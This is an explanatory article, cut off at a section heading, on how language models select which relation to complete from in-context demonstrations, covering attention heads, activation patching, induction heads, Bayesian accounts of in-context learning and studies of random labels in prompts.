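# Task selection in in-context learning: how a language model infers which relation to complete from the demonstrations in its prompt

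## The problem: one input, several possible relations

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task specified by examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). For example, given the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, Kenya →", a model will usually answer "Nairobi". Given "Japan → yen, France → euro, Kenya →", it will usually answer "shilling". Both prompts end with "Kenya →", and neither contains the word "capital" or "currency", so the difference between the answers comes entirely from the examples.

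To answer "Nairobi", a model has to infer from Tokyo and Paris that the answer should be a capital, and then recall Kenya's capital, which cannot be inferred from the prompt. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, call this combination contextual recall. In their example, the prompt pairs landmarks with countries (Niagara Falls with Canada, the Colosseum with Italy), and the model has to infer that the Parthenon should also be paired with a country rather than a year of construction.

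Each worked pair in the prompt, such as "Japan → Tokyo", is a demonstration. The final input, here Kenya, is the query. A relation is a mapping from subjects to answers, such as country to capital. Its answer set is every output it can give, so the answer set for "currency" includes the yen, the euro and the shilling. A task is whatever mapping the demonstrations follow, and relations are one kind of task. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested country-to-capital alongside other kinds, including putting letters into upper case and translating French words. Countries are convenient subjects because each one has many relations, including capital, currency, largest city, language and demonym (the word for a country's people, such as "Kenyan").

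### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how training produces this ability. The model starts with random weights and predicts the next token of a passage, then an algorithm adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the prediction and the real token. This process repeats over billions of steps. Once people start using the model, the weights stay fixed. "Answering" the Kenya prompt therefore means giving "Nairobi" the highest probability after the last arrow.

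Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each token position carries a long vector that starts out as an encoding of the token itself. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the update in one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

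h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position (the last arrow, in the Kenya prompt) into probabilities for the next token. Since the stream is a running sum, researchers can separate out what each component contributed.

Attn in that formula stands for a set of attention heads, the components that move information from earlier positions to the current one. A head compares a vector from the current position with a vector from each position up to and including it, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds information from those positions to the current one in proportion to the weights. (The literature calls the current position's vector a "query", which is unrelated to the query at the end of a prompt.) Information about "Tokyo" or "Paris" can reach the last arrow only through attention heads, so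 any account of task selection has to involve them.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that the layer applies to each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger space, passes every coordinate through a nonlinear function and projects the result back. An MLP at the last arrow has access only to the information about the demonstrations that attention heads have already written there. Barez and colleagues associate MLP layers with transforming features and retrieving facts, which suggests that heads tend to bring over the evidence about the relation and MLPs tend to supply "Nairobi". However, Vasudeva and colleagues construct a toy model that completes the task with attention alone. One head promotes every answer of the right type, and another suppresses every answer that does not belong to the query's subject.

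Activation patching is a common way to find out which components matter. Millière and Buckner explain it, in the second part of their introduction, with the sentence "The capital of France is". A researcher runs the model on that sentence, gets "Paris", and saves the internal activations. The researcher then runs "The capital of Germany is", gets "Berlin", and runs it again with one activation replaced by the corresponding one from the France run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information the model uses. This example changes the subject and keeps the relation. To study task selection, a researcher would instead keep Kenya as the query, copy an activation from the currency prompt into the capital prompt, and see whether the output changes from "Nairobi" to "shilling". Patching gives stronger evidence than a probe, a separate classifier trained to read some property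 from the activations, because a probe can pick up information that doesn't affect the model's output.

### Task selection and its neighbours

In task selection, a model uses the demonstrations to choose among tasks it can already perform. It can already perform a task if it would answer correctly when asked directly, for example for Kenya's capital or its currency. Learning a new mapping from the demonstrations is task learning, which requires separate evidence. The behavioural sign of selection is that when the demonstrations change but the query stays the same, the model's answer changes to the one that is correct under the new relation.

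A model can give a wrong answer because it selected the wrong relation or because it failed to recall the fact, and accuracy alone does not distinguish the two. If the model completes the capital prompt for Kenya with "Kampala", the capital of Uganda, it has the right relation but the wrong fact. If it answers "shilling", it has correctly recalled Kenya's currency but selected the wrong relation. Vasudeva and colleagues therefore score separately whether an answer has the right type and whether it belongs to the right subject.

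Their main experiment separates the two abilities. They trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 256 subjects with eight types of attribute, in which a run of 80 filler tokens before each attribute signalled its type. The model learned the facts, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero when the researchers removed the filler, leaving only subject–attribute pairs. After further training on such pairs for half of the subjects, the model could also complete them for the other half, so the facts about those subjects must already have been in its weights. Some of the initial failure may be due to format, because the model had never seen an attribute come straight after its subject. Large models may not need the same extra training, since ordinary text contains many lists and tables that pair names with facts.

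Hendel and colleagues write the separation as an equation. With S for the demonstrations and x for the query, they propose that the model's output T([S, x]) is close to f(x; A(S)), where A works out the rule from the demonstrations alone and f applies that rule to the query. Task selection is the job of A, in the cases where the rule is one the model already knows. (The result, A(S), is their "task vector".)

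A model can also get the right answer by copying, without using any relation. In the prompt "Kenya → Nairobi, Japan → Tokyo, Kenya →", it can repeat what followed the first "Kenya →". A well-studied mechanism for this in transformers is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it as an attention head that, on a sequence of the form A B … A, attends to B, the token after the earlier A, and raises the probability of B. The mechanism takes two heads in successive layers. The first head copies into B's position the information that A came just before it, and the induction head uses that information to find B. A single layer is not enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, B and the second A initially have no information in common.

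"Nairobi" appears nowhere in the original Kenya prompt, so literal copying cannot produce it. Olsson and colleagues suggested that a looser form of the mechanism, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning in large models. They described their evidence for large models as correlational, and they measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, instead measured accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations, whose correct answer never appeared in the prompt. In 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they disabled groups of heads by replacing their outputs with an average. Above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, as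 long as the researchers left the heads that encode the task intact. Disabling those task-encoding heads reduced accuracy a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. Copying therefore seems to play a minor role in answering prompts like the Kenya one, except in very small models.

Task selection takes place inside the model, after the demonstrations are fixed. Demonstration selection is done by a person or a search program before the model runs. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes it as picking, from a larger pool, the few examples that make a correct output more likely. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats it as the most important influence on how well in-context learning works. The two processes interact, because some sets of demonstrations give the model much less information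 about the task than others. Ranking examples one by one for relevance can produce a set that lacks something essential, even though each example is relevant.

### When demonstrations identify a relation

A demonstration fits a relation if the relation maps its input to its output. To see what a prompt identifies, write down the candidate relations and cross out each one that fails to fit some demonstration. In symbols, if R is the set of candidates and the demonstrations are pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (sₖ, aₖ), the survivors are the relations r in R with r(sᵢ) = aᵢ for every i. (Where a subject has several right answers, as with a country's languages, aᵢ only has to be one of them.) The demonstrations identify a relation when exactly one survives. For the five country relations the elimination goes like this:

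| Demonstration | Relations that survive it |
|---|---|
| France → Paris | capital, largest city |
| Japan → Tokyo | capital, largest city |
| Australia → Canberra | capital |
| Australia → Sydney | largest city |
| Japan → Japanese | language, demonym |
| Brazil → Portuguese | language |
| Brazil → Brazilian | demonym |
| Japan → yen | currency |

By this standard the opening prompt does not identify its relation. France → Paris and Japan → Tokyo are ambiguous demonstrations, which fit two or more candidate relations equally well. Adding more countries whose capital is also their largest city would not help. Australia → Canberra is an identifying demonstration because it fits "capital" and rules out "largest city". The ambiguity is easy to miss because Nairobi is both Kenya's capital and its largest city, so a model that answers "Nairobi" has not shown that it selected "capital". If the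 query were Turkey instead, "capital" would give Ankara and "largest city" would give Istanbul.

Canberra is not the largest city of any country, so the answer alone excludes "largest city". To separate language from demonym, a model has to use the input as well. "Portuguese" is a demonym, but not for Brazil, so the model can exclude "demonym" only by using the pairing of Brazil with Portuguese.

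Demonstrations can identify a relation only relative to a list of candidates. If "seat of government" is added to the five, Australia → Canberra no longer identifies "capital", because Canberra is both. Ruling out the new candidate takes a demonstration such as Netherlands → Amsterdam, since the Dutch government sits in The Hague. With no limit on the candidates, only the full mapping would identify a relation, since "the capital, except that Kenya maps to Lagos" fits every demonstration that leaves Kenya out. An experimenter's list may also differ from the set of tasks a given model can perform. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), which measures how much of a predefined concept a model recovers from demonstrations, includes a check that the demonstrations pick out that concept uniquely. Without such a check, an experimenter can mark a model wrong for an answer that fits the demonstrations.

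### How the question arose

The modern question dates from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave it 10 to 100 demonstrations without updating its weights, and found that scores generally rose with the number of demonstrations. They left open whether the model was learning new tasks "from scratch" or recognising tasks it had met in training, and thought the answer might vary from task to task. Unscrambling words or using a made-up word seemed likely to involve learning on the spot, whereas the ability to translate had to come from training. Country relations are like translation in this respect.

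Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that demonstrations often locate a task the model has already learned. They tested this on French-to-English translation, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. On the larger of two GPT-3 versions, a simple prompt using only the labels "French:" and "English:" scored 33.3 without examples, compared with 27.9 for ten examples in the format of Brown and colleagues. Adding one example to the simple prompt lowered its score to 27.6, apparently because the model tended to treat the example as part of a continuing narrative. With ten examples, the simple prompt scored 33.4, about the same as with none.

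This is only one task, and not all the numbers support their argument. On the smaller model, the prompt without examples scored 23.5, below the 25.1 of the ten-example prompt, and the original GPT-3 paper had reported 38.3 with 64 examples for a model of roughly the larger size. The test does show that the model could translate quite well without examples, so its ability to translate did not come from them.

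If examples locate a task, a good prompt has to rule out the other tasks the examples could fit. Reynolds and McDonell advised prompt writers to make a prompt inconsistent with the continuations they do not want, as well as consistent with the one they do. Later in 2021, Xie, Liang and colleagues formalized the idea of locating a task in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They treated the task as a latent (unobserved) variable that the model infers from what the examples have in common.

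## Task selection as Bayesian inference over known tasks

If the task is an unobserved variable, as Xie and colleagues proposed, then probability theory determines how a predictor should use the demonstrations. Let D stand for the demonstrations (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ), let x be the query, and let r range over the candidate relations. The probability of an answer y is then

p(y | x, D) = Σᵣ p(y | x, r) · p(r | D)

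p(r | D) ∝ p(r) · p(a₁ | s₁, r) · … · p(aₙ | sₙ, r)

The first line averages the answers that each relation would give, weighted by the probability of that relation. The second line, Bayes' rule, gives the weights. The prior p(r) is the probability of relation r before any demonstrations, and the posterior p(r | D) is its probability after them. Each factor p(a | s, r) is a likelihood, the probability that relation r gives answer a for subject s. The sign ∝ means that the products must be rescaled to sum to one. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the demonstrations are independent once the relation is fixed, and that the choice of subjects gives no information about the relation.

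On this account, the predictor can keep weight on several relations at once, and a relation is selected when its posterior weight gets close to one. Eliminating relations that fail to fit a demonstration is the special case in which each relation assigns probability one to its own answer and zero to all others. If each relation instead assigns some probability to other answers, a single typo in the prompt does not permanently rule out the right relation. Bayesian inference can also use the prior to distinguish between relations that fit the demonstrations equally well, which elimination cannot do.

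### A worked example in odds

With two candidates it is easier to work in odds. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods, once for each demonstration. Suppose the only candidates are "capital" and "largest city", and that "capital" starts at 1:4, a probability of 0.2. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

France → Paris and Japan → Tokyo have the same likelihood under both relations, so they multiply the odds by one. Australia → Canberra has a likelihood of, say, 0.95 under "capital" and 0.01 under "largest city". It multiplies the odds by 95 and moves them to 95:4, a posterior of 95/99, or about 0.96. If the query is Turkey, and the same 0.95 and 0.01 apply to Ankara and Istanbul, the prediction changes as follows:

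| Demonstrations so far | Capital : largest city | Posterior of "capital" | Ankara | Istanbul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1:4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo | 1:4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| The same, then Australia → Canberra | 95:4 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

Another demonstration of the same kind, such as Brazil → Brasília, would multiply the odds by 95 again and bring the posterior to 0.9996.

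### How fast a rival relation fades

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The log odds in favour of the true relation are the log prior odds plus one term, log [p(a | s, r) / p(a | s, r′)], for each demonstration, where r is the true relation and r′ the rival. When the answers really do come from r, the average size of that term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two relations' answer distributions. For two distributions P and Q,

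KL(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) · log [P(a) / Q(a)]

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. If K is its average over the subjects that appear in prompts, the odds of the rival after n demonstrations are roughly its prior odds times e^(−nK). These odds shrink exponentially as demonstrations are added, and they shrink faster the more the two relations' answers differ.

France contributes nothing to K. Australia contributes 0.94 × ln 95, or about 4.3, if the two relations swap their probabilities for Canberra and Sydney and agree on every other answer. If one country in five behaves like Australia, K is about 0.86. A rival that starts at 4:1 in its favour then falls to even odds after about two demonstrations, and one that starts at 1000:1 does so after about eight. After ten demonstrations, the odds in favour of these rivals are typically about 0.0008 and 0.19, respectively.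 The prior adds a fixed amount to the log odds while the evidence grows with n, so the prior matters most when there are few demonstrations.

These are typical values, and a particular prompt can be much less informative. Ten countries picked at random from this imaginary world would include none like Australia about 11% of the time, and the prior odds would then be unchanged.

### Prompts that do not look like training text

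The formula assumes that the demonstrations come from the process the predictor has learned. This assumption is doubtful for a language model, because little ordinary text looks like a prompt full of examples. Xie and colleagues set out to prove that task selection can work even when the assumption fails.

In their model of training text, each document has a latent "concept", drawn from a prior. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random from step to step and each state emits a token. A concept is closer to a type of document than to a single relation. Their example is Wikipedia biographies, which tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. A prompt strings together independent examples that share one concept, such as "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". Each example follows the same transitions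 as a biography, but the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is improbable in any biography, and a predictor may wrongly treat it as evidence about the concept.

Their theorem weighs the evidence inside an example against the noise at the joins. Let θ* be the prompt's concept, θ any rival, and k the number of tokens in an example. The rival is distinguishable if

KL₁(θ*‖θ) + … + KLₖ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

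Each term on the left is the average evidence against θ from one token of the example. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the start of an example and from the delimiter between examples. If every rival meets this condition, then as the number of examples grows without limit, the predictor's most likely answer converges to the most likely answer under θ*, and its error rate approaches the lowest possible. This happens because the weight of each rival relative to θ* is e^(n·rₙ), and the condition keeps rₙ negative, which produces the exponential decay described above.

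Longer examples help because each token can add to the left side of the condition while the right side stays fixed. Both the inputs and their pairing with answers count as evidence. Xie and colleagues show, under further assumptions, that when some rival concepts fail the condition, the excess error still shrinks roughly as 1/k, because concepts this hard to tell apart produce similar outputs. This guarantee covers only average error. "Capital" and "largest city" agree on most countries, so confusing them adds little to the average error but still gives the wrong answer for Turkey.

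The theorem needs strong assumptions. The prompt's concept must appear in the training data and allow every hidden-state transition, the delimiter's probability must not differ much between concepts, and the model must have learned the training distribution exactly. The theorem also describes only the limit as the number of demonstrations grows, and gives no figure for three or four.

To test whether trained networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues generated GINC, a small artificial dataset of 1,000 documents (about 10 million tokens in total) built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples (up to 64) and with their length (3 to 10 tokens). It stayed flat when the training data had only one concept. In-context learning also failed when the data contained every possible token transition at random, so varied text alone was not enough and the mixture of concepts mattered.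 With 64 examples of 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 50, a 4-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy, a 16-layer one 85%, and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, 96%. The LSTM may have done best because it resembles a hidden Markov model. Its success suggests that this kind of selection does not depend on attention.

In some GINC settings, models did better with no examples in the prompt than with a few, as Reynolds and McDonell also found in a translation test. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar structure hurts performance until there are enough examples to make up for it.

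### How many demonstrations it takes

Later theorems give rates for a finite number of examples. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, bound how far the posterior is, on average, from the true task θ* after T observations:

average divergence ≤ (1 + ρ) / ((1 − ρ)T) · log(1/π(θ*)) + O(log T / T)

Here π(θ*) is the prior on the true task. The divergence is a Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence, measured per observation, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, determines which Rényi divergence is used. The prior enters only through its logarithm, divided by T. Lowering the prior from 1/10 to 1/1000 triples the first term, so about three times as many observations are needed to bring it back to its previous value. The bound falls as 1/T (apart from the logarithm) rather than exponentially because it also covers continuous ranges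 of tasks, where some other tasks are arbitrarily close to the true one. If the true task has a prior of zero, the error need not vanish.

The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, so Azizian and Hasan also trained transformers on linear regression, using priors with the same variance but different tails. Heavy-tailed priors give unusual tasks more probability. With an unlimited supply of training tasks, they led to worse performance on tasks near the centre of the prior and better performance on tasks far from it. With few training tasks, this advantage disappeared, because a model needs more training tasks to generalise under a heavy-tailed prior. Azizian and Hasan suggest that the same trade-off may apply to text. If so, a model would need fewer demonstrations to select a rare relation if such relations made up a larger share of its training text.

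Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study a mixture of task families. A prompt comes from one of several families of functions, such as linear functions, and the predictor has to work out both the family and the particular function. They show that the cost of not knowing the family is at most a constant times

((1 − α)/α) · e^(−Dk/2) + (m − 1) · e^(−Ck)

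where α is the prior of the true family, k the number of examples, m the number of families, and D and C measure how quickly the examples separate the families. The factor (1 − α)/α is the prior odds against the true family, the 4:1 of the worked example. The remaining error comes from not yet knowing the function within the family. Country relations have no such second stage: once a model has selected "capital", any remaining error is a failure of recall.

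Their experiments used a 12-layer transformer and two families, linear functions and linear functions of tanh(x), each with probability one half. The ideal prediction is computable here, so they could compare the transformer with two references: a Bayesian predictor that has to infer the family, and one that is given it. The transformer followed the first reference closely, and its gap to the second essentially vanished after three or four examples. These families were easy to tell apart, since the coefficients centred on +3 in one and −3 in the other. A harder version had three families and varied the noise:

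| Noise | Posterior on wrong families, 3 examples | Posterior on wrong families, 5 examples | Transformer's squared error, 5 examples | Bayes, family unknown | Bayes, family given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.0010 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |
| 0.3 | 0.080 | 0.0025 | 0.282 | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | 0.093 | 0.0054 | 0.338 | 0.317 | 0.314 |

Between the third and fifth examples, the weight on the wrong families fell 67-fold at the lowest noise and 17-fold at the highest, so noisier demonstrations slow selection, as the theory predicts. Even a tiny weight on the wrong families can greatly increase the prediction error. At the lowest noise, these families kept only 0.1% of the posterior after five examples, yet the Bayesian predictor's error was still eight times that of the predictor given the family. Presumably a few prompts still pointed to the wrong family, and the predictions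 for those prompts were far off.

### What "Bayesian" can mean

Calling in-context learning Bayesian can mean that training makes Bayes' rule the best strategy, that a trained model's outputs match Bayes' rule, or that the model computes a posterior internally. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives a short proof that training favours Bayes' rule. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the average of −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For any given context, the q that minimises this average is the true conditional distribution of the next token. If each training sequence comes from a task drawn from a prior, that distribution is the posterior-weighted average at the start of this section. The proof makes no assumption about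 architecture, so it doesn't show whether a particular network can represent the optimum or whether training will reach it. It also guarantees little about contexts that are rare in training, which may include prompts made of examples, because a model can be badly wrong on them and barely raise its average loss.

An experimenter can test whether a model's outputs match Bayes' rule by designing a task for which the true posterior can be calculated. Agarwal and colleagues gave a transformer a new random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols in each sequence. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, too many to memorise. After k − 1 pairs have been revealed, the correct prediction for a new input gives equal probability to each of the 20 − (k − 1) unused outputs. The uncertainty in the transformer's predictions, measured as entropy, differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits. A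 network of the same size with only MLP layers was off by 1.85 bits. On hidden Markov models, the transformer's error was 0.000075 bits at the sequence length used in training and 0.029 bits at two and a half times that length. In a separate comparison of architectures, a transformer of about the same size was off by 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov task, so this close agreement depends on the training set-up.

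Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, study a setting closer to task selection. They trained transformers on sequences of 64 symbols from three families of random sources in equal proportion, without revealing which family had produced each sequence. They compared the transformers with a Bayesian predictor that was given the families and the prior. After four tokens, the loss of two-layer transformers was about 0.019 bits per token higher than the Bayesian predictor's. For four-layer transformers, the gap was 0.005 bits in one run and 0.003 in another. On sequences drawn from the training mixture, this gap equals the average KL divergence between the two predictors' outputs, so a small gap means that their predictions are close.

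Another of their tests measures the value of a prior. One model was trained on coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. Both then predicted the same flips of coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the first model saved 2.293 bits relative to the second, and the corresponding Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits. The match also held where the Bayesian predictor does badly, which is better evidence for the Bayesian account than good predictions alone. Feder and Urbanke shuffled the symbol labels in a way that broke the structure of the training data, and calculated in advance that the Bayesian predictor would keep losing 2.237 bits per token however long the sequence ran. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's loss was 2.309 bits and the Bayesian predictor's was 2.299.

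These results cover networks with at most a few tens of millions of parameters, each trained on data with a known prior. The same comparison cannot be made for large language models, because nobody can write down the prior over tasks in their training text.

### The martingale objection

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found a way to test large models without knowing their prior. It applies when the items in a prompt are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A predictor that uses Bayes' rule on such data must have the martingale property:

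p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every k

Z is a whole item, such as one demonstration. Under this equation, the model's forecast for the next item is the same as its forecast for a later item. Equivalently, if the model generates some items and adds them to its prompt, its forecast should not change on average, because it has received no new information.

The earlier numbers show why this holds for Bayes' rule. Suppose "capital" has a posterior of 0.2 and the predictor generates its own answer for Australia. It produces Canberra with probability 0.198, which would raise the posterior to 0.96, Sydney with probability 0.762, which would lower it to 0.003, and an uninformative answer with probability 0.04, which would leave it at 0.2. Weighted by their probabilities, the three resulting posteriors average exactly 0.2.

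Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in three experiments with simple artificial data. The martingale property held when the models generated short continuations, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. They concluded that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

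The order of the examples also affects accuracy, even though the product of their likelihoods is the same in any order. When Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of four GINC examples, the accuracy of a 4-layer transformer varied by 10 to 40 percentage points. An ideal predictor for that dataset would be sensitive to order only because order changes the transitions between examples, so most of this variation probably comes from the transformer's imperfect fit to the dataset.

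One could reply that the martingale test rejects a narrower hypothesis, because it assumes a predictor that treats the items as exchangeable. Items in ordinary text are not exchangeable, since lists end, change subject or follow a sequence. A predictor that applied Bayes' rule perfectly to a model of such text would fail the test, because its forecast for the fiftieth item would rightly differ from its forecast for the next one. Feder and Urbanke likewise expect the match with Bayes' rule to break down where the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources.

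If this reply allows any order-dependent model of text, then almost any set of predictions is Bayesian under some prior. The hypothesis therefore predicts nothing unless someone specifies the tasks and the prior in advance, as in the experiments with small transformers. The reply also does not help a user whose data really are exchangeable, since the model's answers will still depend on the order of the examples, which should not matter.

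The objection is weaker for a prompt with a handful of country demonstrations, because the drift appeared over long continuations that the models generated themselves. But the martingale property is only a necessary condition, so satisfying it on short continuations does not confirm the formula.

### From matching outputs to an internal posterior

A match between a model's outputs and Bayesian predictions is weak evidence that the model computes a posterior. In the mapping task of Agarwal and colleagues, the correct prediction gives equal probability to each unused output. A network can produce this prediction by tracking which outputs have appeared, without representing a probability for any of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ mappings. Feder and Urbanke state that agreement in loss does not establish that a model computes a posterior.

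Agarwal and colleagues also found that disabling any one layer of their network raised the error more than tenfold, and that one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. They interpret this to mean that the network first sets up the hypotheses and then eliminates them layer by layer. The ablations show that the prediction depends on every layer, but a network that only kept a list of used outputs might well show the same dependence.

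Different posteriors can also lead to the same prediction. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example with two unknown coefficients whose observed sum is about 1. Under one prior, the posterior centres on both coefficients being about one half, while under another it favours one being near 1 and the other near 0, but leaves open which is which. Both posteriors have the same mean, so comparing average predictions cannot distinguish them.

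Predictive Monte Carlo has a model continue a prompt many times, estimates the task from each completed sequence, and treats the distribution of these estimates as the posterior implied by the model. Starting from an empty prompt gives the implied prior. The method can therefore test whether the model matches both the exact posterior and the training prior, which a comparison of single predictions cannot do. For a transformer trained on coins of every bias, the estimates were close to the exact posterior after a prompt with 5 heads in 32 flips, and close to the training prior after an empty prompt.

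On linear regression with eight training tasks, the implied posterior matched the exact one for prompts from the training distribution. For other prompts, it matched neither of the two reference posteriors that Aswadi and colleagues calculated, one based on the eight training tasks and the other on the wider population those tasks came from. The researchers could not tell whether the model departed from both or the method had failed.

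Predictive Monte Carlo relies on the model's own continuations being exchangeable, or satisfying a similar condition for sequences in which each item depends on the one before. Aswadi and colleagues could not verify this for their small transformers and do not know whether the method works for language models. The drift that Falck and colleagues found is a reason to doubt that it does. If it did, a researcher could let a model extend "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" many times and count how often the new pairs gave capitals and how often they gave largest cities. This would show only the posterior implied by the outputs, and finding one inside the model requires evidence from its hidden states.

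## Which parts of the prompt signal the relation

The calculations with Bayes' rule used one kind of evidence, the probability of each answer given its subject. A real prompt also has a choice of subjects, a layout, separators, an order and sometimes an instruction. Any of these can be more likely under one task than under another and so help a model select a task. A post from the Stanford AI Lab explains that, even with random answers in the demonstrations, in-context learning can work because the other parts of the prompt still provide evidence about the task.

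If the choice of subject counts as evidence, each demonstration (s, a) changes the log odds of relation r over a rival r′ by

log [p(s | r) / p(s | r′)] + log [p(a | s, r) / p(a | s, r′)]

The first term is zero for two country relations if any given country is as likely to appear in one kind of list as in the other. It is large if the alternative relation is, for example, translation into French, because a list of translations would rarely contain only countries. The second term depends on the type of the answer as well as on whether it matches the subject. "Japan → shilling" is false, but it is far more likely in a list of currencies than in a list of capitals.

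### Random answers

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much the pairing of inputs and answers matters by replacing each answer in the demonstrations with a random one from the same answer set. In a currency prompt, this might give "Japan → shilling, France → yen". They used six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3, and 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, normally with 16 demonstrations. They count 12 models because they scored each one in two ways. In the "direct" method, the model predicts the label from the input. In the "channel" method, it predicts the input from each possible label, and its answer is the label that makes the input most probable.

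Min and colleagues found that random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Demonstrations whose labels were all wrong kept 92% to 100% of the benefit of correct labels in three of the four set-ups tested. In the fourth, classification with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, performance fell by nearly 10%.

They then removed other kinds of information from the demonstrations:

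| Change to the demonstrations | Information removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels from the right set | Pairing | 0 to 5 points below correct labels |
| Random English words as labels | Answer set | 5 to 16 points below random labels (direct), 0 to 2 (channel) |
| Inputs from an unrelated text collection | Kind of input | 3 to 16 points below random labels in three of four set-ups |
| Inputs alone, or labels alone | Input–label format | Close to no demonstrations, or worse |

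Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the set of possible answers, the kind of input and the format, while the model already has the mapping from its training. This supports the view that demonstrations locate a known task. It also fits the formula above, because a random label from the right set damages only the evidence that depends on how inputs and labels are paired.

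The result depends on how clearly the set of answers identifies the relation. Labels such as "positive" and "negative" nearly identify the task as judging sentiment, and a list of currencies does the same for "currency". The answers are less informative when candidate relations share them, as "language" and "demonym" do. Random answers should therefore do more harm in such cases, which the 26 datasets were not designed to test.

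### When correct answers matter

Averages over many datasets can hide large differences between them. Min and colleagues reported a drop of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news phrases. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) objected on these grounds and used 17 classification datasets to measure how much accuracy depends on correct labels. Its "sensitivity" is the slope of a straight line fitted to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels in the demonstrations. The average slope was as high as 0.309, meaning that each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. In a task with two labels, random labelling leaves about half of them correct, so a slope of 0.309 predicts a loss of about 15 points.

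The slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The steepest was for hate speech detection, where GPT-J's accuracy with correct labels and with entirely wrong labels differed by as much as 80 points. The pairing of inputs with labels may not explain the whole difference, because when one label is much more common than the other, corrupting the labels also changes how often each one appears, which can shift the model's answers. With balanced labels in the demonstrations, the average slope on the imbalanced datasets was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model.

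Several choices of method help explain why the two studies disagree. The channel method, which Min and colleagues used for many of their main results, gave lower sensitivity than the direct method. A wordier template also lowered sensitivity, presumably because describing the task leaves the labels with less to add. Sensitivity rose with the number of demonstrations, and with model size up to about 6 billion parameters. It was low on tasks the model could barely do, so a small drop in performance with random labels can mean that the model also learned little from correct ones.

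The effect of random labels also depends on how the demonstrations are chosen. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that random labels substantially lowered performance on almost every dataset when the demonstrations were chosen to resemble the test input. This may be because a model can reuse the label of a near-identical example, which makes a wrong label there especially harmful.

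Neither side tested prompts that, like the Kenya one, leave the model to produce an answer without a short list of options. The multiple-choice questions of Min and colleagues come closest, since their correct answers generally do not appear among the demonstrations, but the model only had to choose between the options given. The experiments do show that pairing is only one source of evidence, and that its importance depends on what the rest of the prompt leaves undecided. (Consistently flipped labels raise the further question of whether a model can learn a mapping that contradicts the one it knows.)

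### Separators and template words

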